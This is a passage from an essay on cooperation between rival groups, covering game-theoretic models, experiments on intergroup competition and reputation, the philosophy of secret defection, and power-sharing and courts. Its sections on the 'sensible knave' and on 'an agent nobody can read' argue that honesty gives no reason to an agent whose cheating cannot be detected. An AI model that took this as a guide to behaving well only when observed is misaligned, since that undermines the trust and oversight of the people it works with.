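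Policing requires much more. The victim has to describe the offender well enough for the offender's group to find him, and that group has to know what its members are doing. Outsiders must believe that the punishment happens, though they may never see it. The arrangement fails if members can move away and live among strangers, or if the group's leaders approve of what the offender did. But when it works, the person who made the mistake loses his standing for a while and everyone else keeps trading.

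Fearon and Laitin argue that both arrangements occur in practice. The Ottoman Empire formalised something close to policing. It gave religious communities, known as millets, their own courts and leaders, and held those leaders responsible for keeping order among their members.

The two arrangements can also support each other. A group that expects outsiders to retaliate against all its members has a strong reason to deal with its own troublemakers first.

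### People who want the truce to fail

The offenders discussed so far cheat for a quick gain, but others want cooperation to break down. Political scientists call this second kind spoilers. A single attack can give them what they want by setting off a spiral that turns two whole groups against each other.

When extremists from one group attack another, the damage to trust depends on how much the other side thinks the group's leaders could have prevented. Suppose B's members are 70 percent sure that A's leaders sincerely want peace, and believe that insincere leaders would let any attack go ahead. If they think sincere leaders could stop 90 percent of attacks, a successful attack cuts their confidence to 19 percent. If they think sincere leaders could stop only 20 percent, their confidence falls only to 65 percent. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter made this argument in 2002 and concluded that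 extremists do the most harm to a peace process when the moderates on their side look strong.

A leader who can't control the extremists might therefore be better off admitting it before the first attack. But the other group will then offer less in return for the leader's promises, since they cover fewer people. Even a war that a small minority started can reduce trust and trade between the two groups, which leaves both with less to lose from another war.

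### Groups in the laboratory

Groups also tend to be more competitive than individuals, even when nobody is trying to wreck cooperation. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, and found that groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when group members made the decision together, and when the players could talk freely. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate than when they had it always cooperate. Groups seem more willing than individuals to exploit a partner who never retaliates, which is a reason to reciprocate a group's defections even if one would overlook a friend's.

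*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 398 British students chose once whether to compete. Some thought they were playing against another student. Others thought they belonged to a group of about ten playing against another group, with each group's majority deciding its move. In the group condition, 74 percent chose to compete, compared with 63 percent of individuals. When both sides had equal power, the figures were 69 and 43 percent. Of the players with more power than their opponent, 80 percent competed, compared with 65 percent of those with less.

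Students in the group condition trusted the other side less. They also cared more about out-earning it, and this desire was correlated with competing. So playing as a group may be enough to make strangers with no quarrel slightly hostile to each other, as the Emacs club is to Vi. But the evidence for this is only correlational, and the students had no later rounds in which they could benefit from cooperating.

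People may also treat a group worse than they would treat a person. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions* (McGlynn and Harding, 2009), individuals played ten rounds against either another individual or a group of two to eight. Games between two individuals were more cooperative.

The pattern has at least one exception. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther found that groups cooperated less than individuals, as usual, when the players' choices alone determined the results, but more than individuals when chance also played a part. Chance plays some part in most real dealings between groups, so groups may be more cooperative in practice than the standard games suggest.

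Tomasik hopes that guilt will make partners reliable, but this seems less likely when the partners are groups. Wildschut and Insko cite studies in which people prone to guilt competed less than others against an individual, but more against another group when reminded of their own members' interests. Someone who would feel terrible about letting a friend down may feel just as bad about harming their own group by being generous to its opponents.

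### Answering to one's own side

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, found that people behave worse towards outsiders when their own group is watching, the opposite of what in-group policing assumes. In the study, 236 female students each talked to an opponent by video for a minute and then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Some played for themselves, and others played for a team of three that would share its winnings. Half expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the two people sitting on their side of the room, who in the team condition were their teammates.

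| | Expected to discuss the choice | Choice stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Team members who competed | 50% | 26% |
| Individuals who competed | 14% | 17% |

Having to face their teammates made team members nearly twice as likely to compete, but had no clear effect on individuals. Team members were also much more likely than individuals to think the people on their side wanted them to compete.

This is compatible with Fearon and Laitin's account, in which groups punish a member who cheats outsiders because the two groups will go on dealing with each other. The students' teams were about to disband. But it does suggest that scrutiny by their own group doesn't necessarily make members more peaceful. Members enforce whatever they think the group wants, and they may well assume that it wants to win unless they can see that an offence will hurt them later.

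### How hostile are political opponents?

If hostility makes all this harder, it matters how much people act on it, and experiments with American partisans seem to have produced conflicting results. In *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context*, Tappin and McKay (2019) put 1,354 Democrats and Republicans into groups of six, three from each party. Each person could take $5 for themselves, give $2.50 to each of the three players from their own party (including themselves), or give $2.50 to all six. Anyone who chose the second option gave up money to help their own side but not their opponents, even though including the opponents would have cost nobody anything.

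Only 16.8 percent chose that option in the first study and 14.5 percent in the second, while 58 percent in both chose to benefit everyone. Participants thought poorly of the other party's moral character, but this predicted their choices only weakly. The estimated chance of shutting out opponents was 8 percent for people who rated both parties as equally moral and about 20 percent for the most polarised. Beliefs about their own side predicted participants' choices far more strongly. A participant's odds of shutting out the opponents rose about fivefold for each of the two fellow partisans they expected to do the same.

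Other researchers have found more hostility. In a study that Tappin and McKay review, Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood had partisans share money with another person. They gave allies more than in a control condition, and opponents less by about the same amount. In *Divided We Act*, by Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues, about 1,800 Americans each divided $10 between a supporter and an opponent of Donald Trump. When nobody was watching, the median partisan gave 75 percent to the person on their own side.

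Much of the disagreement probably arises because helping an opponent hurts one's own side in some studies but not in others. When people divide a fixed sum, every dollar for the opponent is a dollar less for the ally, so a lopsided split may show loyalty more than spite. In Tappin and McKay's game, people could include the opponents without taking anything from their own side, and most did. Pelc's survey fits the same pattern, since respondents readily accepted a deal that gave neither party an advantage.

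Willingness to cooperate also depends on who the other group is. Tappin and McKay adapted their game from the German experiments in which 85 percent of contributors excluded a morally opposed group, supporters of the NPD, a party widely regarded as neo-Nazi. In the American studies, only about a fifth of those who gave up the $5 excluded their opponents. Ordinary party rivals should therefore be able to agree on projects that help both sides, but they will find it harder to accept terms that visibly make their own people worse off.

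### Punishment no matter what one does

Dimant and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when someone is watching. Participants divided the first $10 in private, then another $10 knowing that an observer could punish them. The observer could take any part of a participant's 100-point bonus, and paid 3 points for every 10 taken.

Participants saw in advance what the pool of possible observers considered the right split. In one condition, almost all the observers favoured equal shares. In another, they disagreed more, and in a polarised condition many favoured opposite extremes. The average view was an equal split in every condition. The researchers scored the inequality of each participant's division from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (everything to one person).

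| Condition | Average inequality |
|---|---|
| No observer | 0.41 |
| Observers mostly agree on equal shares | 0.22 |
| Observers disagree somewhat | 0.26 |
| Observers are polarised | 0.33 |

So the threat of punishment made people fairer, but it did less than half as much when the observers were polarised.

This happens because the observers' penalties rose, on average, in proportion to the distance between the actual split and the one they wanted. Suppose an observer takes 10 points for every $1 of difference, and is equally likely to want all $10 to go to the Trump supporter or to his opponent. An equal split is $5 away from either ideal, so it always loses 50 points. Giving everything to one person loses either nothing or 100 points, for an average of 50. Splitting equally no longer reduces the average penalty, so people may as well favour their own side.

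Dimant and colleagues reweighted the observers' real decisions to match the polarised pool and found that the average punishment was almost the same for every split. Participants expected punishment to vary little, but it varied even less than they expected, so better-informed participants might have been even less fair. In a follow-up experiment, seeing the observers' views made no difference when the observers couldn't punish. This makes it unlikely that the polarised pool had affected participants by changing their minds about what was right.

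The researchers built the polarised pool by selecting observers, and told participants that it wasn't typical. Real partisans were less divided than this pool. The most common view among both supporters and opponents of Trump was that equal shares were right, but the most common guess was that each camp wanted more for its own.

### Tit-for-tat between hostile groups

Groups are less reliable than individuals at both halves of tit-for-tat, rewarding help and penalising defection. Suppose the Vi club organises with probability x in the year after the Emacs club has organised, and with probability y in the year after it hasn't. Organising is then worthwhile for the Emacs club only if δ × (x − y) is at least 0.8. When the Vi club always responds in kind, x − y is 1, so δ alone must be at least 0.8.

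In a divided club, x falls because some members resent any deal with Emacs and sabotage it, and y rises because others blame a defection on a few hotheads and keep helping. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.1, the Emacs club should organise only if it is certain that the fairs will never end. Between clubs that are indifferent to each other, a δ of 0.63 would be enough. If the divided club's response varies as little as the polarised observers' punishments did, x and y are nearly equal, and the Emacs club should not organise however long it expects the fairs to continue.

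Retaliating harder doesn't help if the punishment falls on people who kept the agreement, because it lowers x as well. A group can do better by responding to how the other side treats its offenders. If an Emacs member tears down the Vi club's posters, the Vi club can keep the agreement as long as the Emacs club replaces the posters and disciplines the vandal. It can count the vandalism as a defection only if the Emacs club protects him. When the Emacs club punishes its own offender, the Vi club needs to rely less on forgiveness, which is very risky between hostile groups.

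This gives the Emacs leaders an incentive to punish a scapegoat, or to put on a show of discipline and let the vandal back in later. The Vi club also needs proof that convinces its own members, since those who think the vandalism went unpunished may take revenge. The clubs can make this easier by agreeing on what counts as an offence, who will investigate and what the penalty will be before either side has a culprit to defend.

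## Reputation, and whether to defect in secret

If the Emacs club breaks its agreement with the Vi club, other clubs at the fair will hear about it, and so will donors and students who were thinking of joining. Their reactions may matter more to the Emacs club than anything the Vi club can do. In indirect reciprocity, third parties help someone because they know she has helped others. Helping a group can therefore be rewarded even if that group will never be able to return the help.

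### How much onlookers must know

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when cooperation based on reputation can last. In their model, strangers from a large population meet in pairs, and one of each pair can help the other. If they help, the helper loses c and the recipient gains b. The same two people almost never meet again. Some people never help. The others, called discriminators, help everyone except those they know refused to help at their last opportunity. Each discriminator knows the records of a fraction q of the population.

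Someone who refuses to help saves c. But the next person who could help him has a chance q of knowing about the refusal and turning him away, which costs him b. Helping can therefore pay only if

q > c/b.

Suppose that when one club lends another a spare table, the lender loses 2 points (c) and the borrower gains 8 (b). For reputation to sustain cooperation, each club must know more than a quarter of the others' records. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where q is the fraction of records each club knows. This threshold is 3 if q is 0.5 and 11 if q is 0.3.

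Hostility makes the condition harder to meet, as it does for direct repayment. If the Emacs club counts half of Vi's gain as a loss, it loses 6 points instead of 2 by lending Vi the table. Help from a third club it isn't hostile to is still worth 8, so q has to be above three-quarters.

Reputation also sustains cooperation less well in large groups, where a smaller share of people see any one act. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each decision, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperative strategies made up an average of 90 percent of a population of 20, 47 percent of a population of 50 and 18 percent of a population of 100.

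### Fair and unfair refusals

The simplest way to track reputation is to give people a good mark for helping and a bad mark for refusing. But then someone who helps only people with good marks gets a bad mark herself when she refuses a known cheat, and others may refuse to help her in the next round. Observers can avoid this by considering whom she refused.

*Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) reviews a search by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa through 4,096 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others. Only eight of the judging rules could keep cooperation going. Under all eight, people earn approval for helping someone in good standing and disapproval for refusing to. A person in good standing can also refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing her own good standing.

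Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and a wider range of games. In the most stable cooperative societies, people judged others by the same rule they acted on. When mistakes were very rare, the only highly cooperative combinations that were stable in every game also had people in bad standing cooperate to make amends.

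These results suggest that helping an unpopular rival can hurt a group's reputation. Under the rules that Peña and colleagues found stable in every game, helping someone in bad standing counts as a fault. If the other clubs all think Vi is a menace, the Emacs club may damage its own name by lending Vi a table.

The searches also assumed that everyone agrees on who is in good standing. Sigmund describes simulations by Satoshi Uchida in which people formed their own opinions of each other. Under a strict rule that condemns helping people in bad standing, even the smallest gap in people's information eventually made these opinions random, so they did no better than if they had tossed coins. A milder rule that always approves of helping did much better. Hostile groups often disagree about who started a quarrel, so strict judgement is probably a poor way to keep the peace between them.

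### What people reward

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, measured how much people's helpfulness depends on having a public record. Eighty students in Zurich played in groups of 16 for 80 rounds. They were paired at random, and one student in each pair could give up 6 points so that the other received 15. Each student had a public record of their last five decisions for half of the rounds and none for the other half.

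When the recipient had a full record, donors helped 74 percent of the time if their own decisions were public and 37 percent of the time if they were private. Twenty of the 80 students never helped in private but did so several times in public. Even in private, donors favoured recipients with better records, though they gained nothing by it, and this made a good record worth having.

Students who helped much more in public than in private earned more than the others. The most profitable record was helping in four of the last five decisions, which earned about 2.4 points a round after costs, compared with 1.9 for helping in all five. An agent with no sympathy for anyone would have done well in this game by helping often in public and never in private.

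van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, found a similar reward outside the laboratory. They created profiles on an international website whose members provide travellers with a free service, and sent 189 requests. Members accepted 28.1 percent of requests from profiles with a history of providing the service to others, and 12.9 percent of requests from otherwise identical profiles without one. They may have been rewarding past kindness, or they may simply have thought that an experienced host would make a safer guest.

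It is less clear whether people excuse justified refusals, as the theory requires. In *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) asked people to judge characters in short scenarios. A refusal usually lowered a character's reputation by one step, from good to neutral or from neutral to bad, but refusing someone with a bad reputation left the character's own reputation unchanged.

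*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reports a study of 604 people in Japan. On a 100-point scale, participants rated someone who had refused to help a good recipient about 16 points lower than someone who had refused to help a bad one. Yet they said they were more willing to give money to the first person. Tateishi and Imada have no firm explanation for this, and the choices were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people don't always give more help to those they rate more highly.

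The effect of an audience also varies widely. The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* found that being observed makes people only slightly more helpful on average. The students in Zurich responded more strongly, perhaps because they could see exactly how a good record would benefit them.

### When one member's conduct marks the whole community

*Considering Considerateness* (Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that members of a community have additional reasons to treat others well. If a member misleads a donor, she may lose standing among her colleagues and weaken their trust in one another. Outsiders may also think worse of the whole community and be less willing to join or help it. A community that damages its reputation for a quick gain may find it slow and difficult to rebuild.

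How much the community's lost goodwill matters to a member depends on what she wants. Suppose a misleading appeal gains her own project 1 point but loses each of the community's 50 projects, including hers, 0.1 points in goodwill. If she cares only about her own project, she gains 0.9 points overall. If she cares equally about all 50, she loses 4 points overall, because the projects lose 5 points in total and gain 1. The argument against such appeals is therefore strongest for people who share a cause, such as the effective altruists Schubert and colleagues were writing for.

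They allow that someone who behaves badly may forfeit friendliness and cooperation. But they advise against responding with dishonesty, because onlookers will take it as a sign of how one treats everybody. They also recommend saying openly why one is being unfriendly, so that onlookers can more easily recognise a justified refusal. They do not measure how much reputation a community loses in this way, and they describe their analysis as cursory.

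### The Foole and the sensible knave

The risk of a damaged reputation doesn't deter someone who expects never to be found out. Hobbes's Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break agreements when doing so benefits him, says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. Springborg (2010) observes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that Hobbes adapted the line from a psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God. According to *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, the Foole turns Hobbes's own principle of self-interest against justice. Hobbes therefore can't just reply that breaking agreements is wrong.

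Hobbes answers that the Foole is making a bad bet. Nobody can survive without allies, and allies will expel a man once they learn that he thinks it reasonable to deceive them. He can stay only if they misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on that, so deceiving them is unwise even if he happens to get away with it.

Hobbes's reply works best against a Foole who announces his views. A Foole who hides them may have good reason to expect his allies to misjudge him. The reply also depends on the stakes. In Hobbes's state of war, an outcast is likely to die, so even a small risk of discovery is too much, but a club that cheats at a university fair risks much less.

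Hume's *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) gives the argument for defecting in secret to a more careful character, the sensible knave. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule and almost always follows it. He cheats only when he can gain a good deal without noticeably damaging the trust on which everyone relies.

Hume admits that it would be hard to convince a knave who cheats only when he expects to get away with it. He says that honest people value a clear conscience more than anything the knave can win by cheating. He also thinks that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation usually give in to some larger temptation and lose everyone's trust. The appeal to conscience doesn't work on an agent without one. The warning about temptation is stronger, but it applies only to knaves with poor self-control.

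### The price of discovery

We can calculate how likely discovery must be to deter cheating. Suppose the clubs have a 95 percent chance of meeting again after each fair, and each will stop cooperating for good if it catches the other cheating. The Emacs club could gain 10 points by pretending to organise while secretly working on its booth. If the Vi club found out, the Emacs club would lose 2.5 points at each later fair. It can expect 19 more fairs, so its expected loss would be 47.5 points. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of discovery is below about 21 percent. Cheating every year would make discovery almost certain eventually, but it wouldn't change this threshold, because the gains would add up too.

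A 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating between clubs that are indifferent to each other. It can also be enough between hostile clubs if other clubs are watching. If three other clubs had similar agreements with the Emacs club and would also abandon it for cheating, it would lose four times as much and the threshold would again be about 5 percent.

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik advises against secretly harming other value systems, because a single slip could ruin a reputation and deception may show in ways the deceiver doesn't notice. If he is right, people will tend to underestimate the risk of being caught. Suppose the Emacs club thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, but the true chance is 30 percent. It will cheat, expecting to gain about 5 points, when on average it will lose about 4. A club that often makes such mistakes does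 better with a rule against cheating in secret.

Tomasik goes further and recommends becoming someone who wants to help other value systems whether or not anyone finds out. He concedes that this may take "a little bit of faith", but argues that nearly everyone would be unlikely to recognise something like the Golden Rule if it were bad policy. This is weak evidence, because everyone gains when other people are honest, so parents and preachers have good reason to teach honesty even if cheating in secret benefits the cheat.

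His argument is still a good one against overconfidence. But if an agent has estimated the risk correctly and found it small enough to take, the argument gives that agent no reason to be honest.

### Constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole by asking what kind of person best achieves her own aims. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves her aims best at each moment. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else. Others will trust constrained maximisers, so they can make agreements that straightforward maximisers can't.

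This advantage depends on whether people can tell the two kinds apart. Let h be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let f be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one takes her for an ally and gets exploited. In all other cases both sides defect. If a share r of the population is constrained, then being constrained pays when

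h/f > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × (P − S)/(R − P).

With the payoffs from the fair, the right-hand side is 5 + 4(1 − r)/r. Between indifferent clubs it is 2 + (1 − r)/r. The table shows how many times larger h must be than f.

| Share of the population that is constrained | Indifferent clubs | Clubs at the fair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 11 | 41 |

If everyone could read everyone else perfectly, f would be zero, and being constrained would be worthwhile as long as there was anyone else to cooperate with. If nobody could read anybody, h and f would be equal, and being constrained would never be worthwhile, because the right-hand side is always above 1. Gauthier thought that real people are somewhere in between, or "translucent". Whether that is enough depends on the payoffs and on how many other people are constrained. When half the population is constrained,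 an h/f ratio of 4 is enough for indifferent clubs but less than half of what hostile ones need.

Critics object that even if a disposition benefits the person who has it, the acts it leads to may not be rational. In Derek Parfit's example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to hurt the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to carry them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

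Suppose the Vi club has organised its half of a joint fair because it trusted the Emacs club. The Emacs club has already benefited from being trustworthy, and would now gain by cheating if nobody found out. Gauthier replies that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on. This seems to assume what he needs to prove, because cheating at that moment still has the better result by the Emacs club's own values. Gauthier has shown that an agent can benefit from being the kind that won't cheat, which is a reason to become that kind of agent if possible.

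Gauthier's comparison of two types also leaves out the sensible knave, who acts like a constrained maximiser whenever anyone might notice. If his willingness to make exceptions doesn't show, he gets all the benefits of trust as well as the gains from cheating.

### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve part of this problem. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating will keep her word even when cheating would benefit her. If she also blushes, or her voice changes when she lies, other people can tell she has these feelings and will choose her as a partner.

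Frank's account avoids Parfit's objection because he never claims that each honest act benefits the person who performs it. An honest person may lose money by returning a wallet she could safely have kept. The feelings behind her honesty make up for such losses by attracting partners, and she can't switch them off when a good chance to cheat comes along.

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise a trustworthy partner. Strangers talked for half an hour, then played a prisoner's dilemma once and predicted each other's choices. Players whose partners expected them to defect did so at roughly twice the overall rate. People can therefore do better than chance, although the players still misjudged many partners.

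Frank didn't expect honesty to eliminate cheating. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking, and cheaters who imitate honest people can prosper until checking becomes worthwhile again. An agent who feels no guilt also can't just decide to start feeling it, though a person may be able to develop the habit over years.

Emotions are also less reliable between groups, where guilt can lead people to favour their own side. The Vi club can see the Emacs president blush, but that may not reveal what her club will do, because the committee may overrule her.

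### An agent nobody can read

All three arguments fail for an agent that can hide its actions and motives perfectly. It faces no risk of discovery, so Tomasik's warning doesn't apply. Others can't tell it from a constrained maximiser, so it loses nothing by not being one. And if it can imitate honest feelings, it doesn't need real ones. Some decision theorists think such an agent may still have a reason to cooperate with others who reason as it does, but that reason doesn't depend on what anyone can observe.

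Few agents can be sure that their defection will stay secret. The 20 students in Zurich who never helped in private could be sure because the experimenters had told them exactly when their decisions would be public. Outside a laboratory, people have to guess whether they will be found out. They therefore still have a reason to be reliable, which grows stronger the more easily others can read their character or discover what they have done, and the more cooperation others would then withdraw.

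By this standard, groups usually have a stronger reason than individuals not to cheat in secret, because more people know their secrets. Suppose everyone in the Emacs club who knows about the pretence at the fair has a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If five people know, the chance of discovery is about 5 percent, below the 21 percent needed to deter the club. Once 24 people know, the chance exceeds 21 percent, and the club is better off not cheating.

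A group can also make its conduct easier to check, for instance by publishing its accounts or letting a rival's auditor inspect them. It gives up some chances to cheat, but partners may then offer it agreements they would not risk with a more secretive group.

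## Sharing power today because it may be lost tomorrow

A group that controls the government can often ignore what others think of it. It could give every contract and public office to its supporters, harass its critics and rewrite the election law. But it may lose power some day, and its rivals will remember how it treated them. It may also need those rivals as allies against somebody else. Either possibility gives the group a reason to protect its rivals, even if it dislikes their values and would rather they didn't succeed.

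### What a ruling party risks

Suppose two parties share a budget, and whichever is in power decides how to divide it. Each values a share of the budget at the square root of the share's size, so half the budget is worth about 0.71 and all of it is worth 1. Such diminishing returns made some groups prefer half a disputed prize to a coin toss for the whole. In each later period, party A holds power with probability q, whatever happened before, and party B holds it otherwise.

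If the parties always split the budget equally, each gets 0.71 a period. If A takes everything, B will do the same whenever it can, and they will never share again. A then gets 1 now and an average of q in each later period. If δ is the chance that there will be another period, sharing is at least as good for A when

δ ≥ (1 − √½)/(1 − q).

The threshold is about 0.59 when the parties are evenly matched. It rises to 0.73 if A has a 60 percent chance of holding power. Once A's chance exceeds 71 percent, A does better by taking everything, even if the contest will never end.

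A party that strong may still agree to share if it gets more than half. The table shows which fixed division is easiest to sustain, given that B must also be willing to respect it when B is in power.

| A's chance of holding power | Lowest δ for an equal split | A's share in the easiest division | Lowest δ for that division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 58% | 0.59 |
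| 70% | 0.98 | 67% | 0.61 |
| 80% | none | 76% | 0.64 |
| 90% | none | 86% | 0.70 |

A weak party can often keep some protection by accepting worse terms. Only a party that is certain to stay in power forever lacks this reason to share it.

A party can also be the favourite at the next election but not in the long run. Suppose whichever party is in power, A or B, has an 80 percent chance of keeping it at each election. An equal split is then stable if δ is at least 0.78. A has to put more weight on the future than it would if elections were even, but it can still expect to spend about half of a long future in opposition.

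The argument depends on diminishing returns. With constant returns, evenly matched parties would have no reason to share instead of taking what they can now. Hostility also makes sharing harder. If each of two evenly matched parties counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, the threshold for an equal split rises from 0.59 to 0.86.

### Compromise without a contract

Parties gain and lose strength over time. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The dynamics of political compromise*, studied two parties that share a fixed budget as their strength changes. As they explain in an earlier version, *A Theory of Political Compromise*, the party in power has the final say each time the budget is divided, so any cooperation is tacit.

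They found that a governing party's share depends on how strong it is now and on whether it has been stronger since it last took office. When its hold on power tightens, the party needs a larger share because it is more tempted to take everything. It keeps that larger share if its hold later loosens, because the prospect of keeping it helped persuade the party not to take everything when it was strongest.

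They also found that supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain whoever is in power, can reduce compromise. A version of the budget example shows how a legal safeguard might do this. Suppose the parties are evenly matched and δ is 0.5. An equal split isn't stable, but the governing party can be trusted to hand over 36 percent and keep 64. Each party then averages 0.70 a period, almost as much as an equal split would give.

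Now suppose the constitution guarantees the opposition 10 percent. Losing power then does less harm, so the governing party has less reason to share. With these numbers, it will never give more than the required 10 percent, and each party's average falls to 0.63. But the guarantee would help parties with a very short future together, because without it they would share almost nothing.

Fear of the other side's policies can encourage moderation too. Acemoglu (2022), in *Political Economy Lecture 16*, gives a condition under which a governing party will adopt the policy voters want instead of its own favourite. Suppose that if it doesn't, voters will replace it for good with a rival that follows its own favourite policy. Suppose also that a party's loss is the squared distance between the actual policy and its favourite. If both parties are equally far from the voters, the governing party stays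 moderate when its discount factor, δ, is at least one quarter. If the rival is twice as far away, one ninth is enough.

More patience doesn't always make compromise easier. *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009) models a legislature and finds a compromise that lasts only if members discount the future neither too little nor too much. With more legislators, this compromise is possible over a wider range of discount rates.

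Parties that fear losing power can protect themselves without sharing it. *Divide and Diverge* (Bonomi 2024) models two parties that care only about power and value each additional unit of it less. They adopt different platforms because each then has a loyal base of voters who stay with it when opinion swings. Both can gain from a more polarised electorate, because polarisation makes their share of power steadier. So the risk aversion that makes sharing attractive in the budget example can also lead parties to divide the public.

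### Courts as insurance

An independent court can settle disputes about whether a party has broken a bargain, but it cannot enforce its rulings by force. A government that dislikes a ruling can often ignore it or replace the judges. According to *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003), even American federal judges are only as independent as elected officials allow.

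Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, explains why a government might tolerate a court that limits its power. Each party accepts the limits while in office because the same court will restrain its rivals when they take over. Scholars call this the insurance theory of courts. Stephenson concludes that the arrangement lasts only if the parties compete closely enough, the judges are moderate enough, and the parties dislike risk and care about the future. Moderation matters because a party gains little from a court that usually sides with its opponents.

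Stephenson compared countries and found some support for the predicted link between political competition and independent courts. Mark Ramseyer's 1994 comparison of the United States and Japan also fits the prediction. The two main American parties alternate in power, while the Liberal Democratic Party governed Japan from 1955 to 1993. Japan's ruling party had little need of protection from a future government, and Ramseyer argued that it used judges' careers to influence them. In later work with Eric Rasmusen, he found that judges who ruled against the government in sensitive cases tended to get worse postings.

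Tom Ginsburg made a similar argument in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). The politicians who designed South Korea's constitutional court in the late 1980s couldn't tell who would win the next election, and they created a strong court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the constitutional reforms, the court was weaker at first.

But close competition can also make governments interfere more with courts. Maria Popova compared Russian and Ukrainian court cases about who could stand in the parliamentary elections of 2002 and 2003. Ukraine's politics were more competitive, yet its courts were more likely to favour candidates close to the government. In a study of many democracies, Aylin Aydın found that political competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent courts in developing ones.

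The budget example suggests a reason for this difference. It treats each party's chance of holding power as fixed, but a government that controls the judges may be able to disqualify its opponents and raise its chance of staying in office. Control of the courts is worth more when an election is close. Insurance therefore works best where a government can't use the courts to avoid losing.

A party that expects to lose may also appoint friendly judges instead of supporting neutral ones. After losing the election of 1800, the American Federalists created new federal judgeships and filled them before leaving office. Their opponents abolished the posts in 1802. The Federalists had tried to protect only themselves, so the new government had no reason to keep the judgeships.

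Some governments may respect courts for reasons unrelated to losing power to a rival. In *Court of Public Opinion* (2003), Stephenson shows that voters who know less than their government may force it to give courts power to hold it to account. A government that expects to stay in office may also want strong courts if friendly judges can strike down laws that it can't get the legislature to repeal. An independent court is therefore weak evidence that rival parties have made a bargain.

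### Partners who fear being next

Members of a ruling group can have a reason to protect each other even in a dictatorship, where there may be no elections to lose and no court to appeal to. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied groups in which any members who together hold more than half of the power can expel the rest. Expelled members lose their power permanently, and nobody can make a binding promise.

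Suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the remaining two would then expel the weaker. If the rulers with 4 and 5 removed the one with 3, for example, the ruler with 4 would be expelled next. Knowing this, the weaker member of any pair refuses to join an attack on the third ruler, so all three survive.

The ruler with 4 units of power protects the ruler with 3, whether or not they like each other, because they can restrain the ruler with 5 only by combining their power. But if the strongest ruler's power rose to 8, it would exceed their combined 7, and he could expel them both.

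Equality can make the group less safe. If all three had equal power, two of them could safely expel the third, because neither could then expel the other. Extra strength can also be dangerous to the ruler who has it. If a fourth ruler with a power of 10 joins the original three, they can use their combined power of 12 to remove him safely, because the three of them will be stable afterwards.

The model assumes that everyone looks ahead and knows exactly how strong the others are. A ruler who wrongly believes he could defend himself later may join an attack that leads to his own removal. Members of a large group may also leave it to each other to resist a leader who is gathering power. The leader can then take control even though the members could stop him by acting together.

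### Rawls's objection

The philosopher John Rawls thought that self-interest was a poor foundation for living together. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he compares an agreement based on self-interest, which he calls a modus vivendi, to a treaty between hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, but if conditions change, either will pursue its own goals even if that harms the other.

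Rawls gives the example of religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either side would stop once it became dominant. Rawls tests an agreement by asking whether a group would still support it after its power had grown.

Rawls preferred what he called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice for their own moral reasons. A group that supports toleration because it thinks toleration is right will continue to do so after it becomes dominant, but its reason is no longer purely instrumental. An agent that does not think toleration is right can only hope that its rivals come to think so.

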